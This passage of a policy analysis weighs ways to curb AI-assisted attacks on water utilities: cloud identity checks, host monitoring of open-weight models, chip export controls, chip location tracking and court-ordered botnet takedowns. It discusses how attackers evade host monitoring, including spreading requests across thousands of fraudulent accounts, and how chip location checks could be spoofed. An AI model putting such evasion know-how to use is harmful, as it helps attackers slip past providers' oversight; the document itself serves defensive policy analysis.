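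Identity checks would also put privacy at risk, because cloud companies would have to collect documents from many people who have done nothing wrong, and hackers could steal those documents. The department could reduce both problems by requiring checks only for servers powerful enough to run a large model, which would exempt most people who rent space for a website. But ARTEX runs on an ordinary rented server and sends its requests to a model elsewhere, so the narrower rule would not cover it.

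### Companies that run open-weight models for customers

A company that rents out bare servers usually can't see which models its customers run on them, but one that offers an open-weight model as a service receives every request, so it can look for signs of an attack and refuse to continue.

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that governments should concentrate on companies that provide access to models. These companies can see how customers open accounts, pay, hide their location and phrase their requests "long before any regulator can", so they may be able to prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. Stout also thinks rules for services are more likely to survive in court than restrictions on weights.

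The US government has not adopted the proposal to make hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches, and no federal law specifically requires companies to monitor the open-weight models they run. With such a requirement, companies could catch attackers like those behind LameHug, but not attackers who run the model on their own machines.

Even a well-funded company also struggles to keep out determined customers. Stout notes Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, few enough that a single account might not look unusual. An attack on one waterworks could need far fewer accounts.

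Monitoring also means the host examines what lawful customers write. A utility that asks a model to check its control software for flaws would be sending the kind of request that filters are designed to catch, and might prefer to run the model itself. The host could intrude less by screening requests with software and having staff read only the suspicious ones, but the utility would still have to trust the host with sensitive information.

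### Limits on chip sales

American export controls restrict where companies can sell advanced AI chips. Until November 2026 they had a large gap, because a Chinese company that wasn't allowed to buy these chips could rent them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export.

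Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of smuggling. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

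"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips,

or about 94 servers with eight chips each. An attacker who needs one such server to run a trillion-weight model would use about 1% of the permitted amount.

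This is intentional, since the rule's stated purpose is to stop companies in these countries from training advanced models. The rule could help utilities indirectly by delaying the next strong open-weight model. The White House has accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand to build Kimi K3, and the new rule targets that kind of arrangement. But Kimi K3 is already public, and people can run it on chips sold years ago.

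Developers can also still rent chips inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate that American data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance accounts for most of that share. The researchers estimate its rented capacity at roughly 60,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's best, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on American soil. An attacker would have the same reason to rent outside the United States.

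Smuggling is another way round the controls. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Konstantin Pilz, one of the researchers behind the estimate, told Rogelberg that the new licences will probably push smuggling networks towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe. A developer that trains models has to take such risks repeatedly because it needs thousands of chips, while an attacker needs only eight and can buy them second-hand.

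Stout calls the chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps" and argues that they have encouraged Chinese companies to develop replacements. He cites research on a 2007 American export rule, which reduced China's imports of the targeted goods in the short term but led the affected companies to spend more on research and file more patents. This is a strong argument against relying on chip controls for decades. A delay of a year or two would still be valuable if utilities used it to disconnect exposed PLCs, though their record gives little reason to expect that all of them would.

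The controls also burden buyers with no connection to China. The Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule would have covered more lawful buyers without affecting chips already in use.

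### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act would help the government find smuggled chips by requiring a way to check the location of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 9 December its sponsors had got some of its language into the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

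One method in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is to send the chip a signal from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. To make the chip seem closer, the owner would have to copy the secret key that identifies it and use the key on another machine near the server.

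The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Still, engineers have already demonstrated the timing method on H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), so the basic technique evidently works.

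The bill may not require anyone to use it. In the committee's version, the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead, and would have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they knew was coming. Unannounced inspections would address this problem.

Supporters say that location checks don't let the government watch what people do with their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that better tracking would let American companies export more chips, because officials could concentrate on smugglers instead of restricting everyone. Both points are reasonable, but tracking that reveals only a chip's location would do little about misuse. A chip in a German data centre could pass every location check while running an attack on a waterworks.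 Officials could detect the attack only if the chip also reported what it was running, which would intrude far more on lawful users.

### Disabling machines during a campaign

Authorities can also target the machines an attacker is using. In December 2023 the FBI targeted those used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group hid that its traffic came from China by sending it through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The botnet consisted of hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States, mostly Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security fixes.

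The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes the operation, which the department announced in January 2024. The government first tested its method on the same kinds of router to make sure they would keep working. With a court's permission, it then deleted the malware from the infected routers and blocked them from communicating with the machines that controlled the botnet. The FBI notified the owners, or asked their internet providers to do so when it had no contact details.

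The FBI took these routers away from Volt Typhoon by removing the malware from them, without needing to find every copy of it. But the group kept its own copies and could infect other routers. The blocks were also temporary. If owners restarted their routers without taking further precautions, the group could infect them again. In November 2024, about eleven months after the operation, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the botnet with old Cisco and Netgear routers.

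Eleven months of disruption is useful, even against a state-backed group. The method can also work on a much larger scale. Later in 2024, American authorities disrupted another Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices, and its operators failed to stop them, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

A similar operation could work against a worm that runs an open-weight model on its victims' machines. Such a worm avoids cloud identity checks and chip controls because its victims have already bought the hardware. Officials could delete the worm and its copy of the model from each infected machine they could reach, but they would have to work faster than the worm spread. All other copies of the model would remain. If an attacker rented a server instead, the hosting company could switch it off as soon as someone identified it, but a foreign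 company might refuse or take days to answer.

The main weakness of these operations is that they are slow. The FBI and other agencies warned about Volt Typhoon's campaign in May 2023, seven months before the court order. Some intrusions with ARTEX took under three hours, so a utility under attack can't wait for a court and has to disconnect the affected equipment itself.

Some people will object to the FBI altering privately owned routers without asking first. The Justice Department says that a court approved the operation, and that it neither collected content from the routers nor affected their normal functions. That is a good answer for a home router, where a mistake might cut off a family's internet for a day. Officials would need to be much more careful with a utility's PLCs, because deleting the wrong program could stop a pump. They should leave that work to staff who know the plant.
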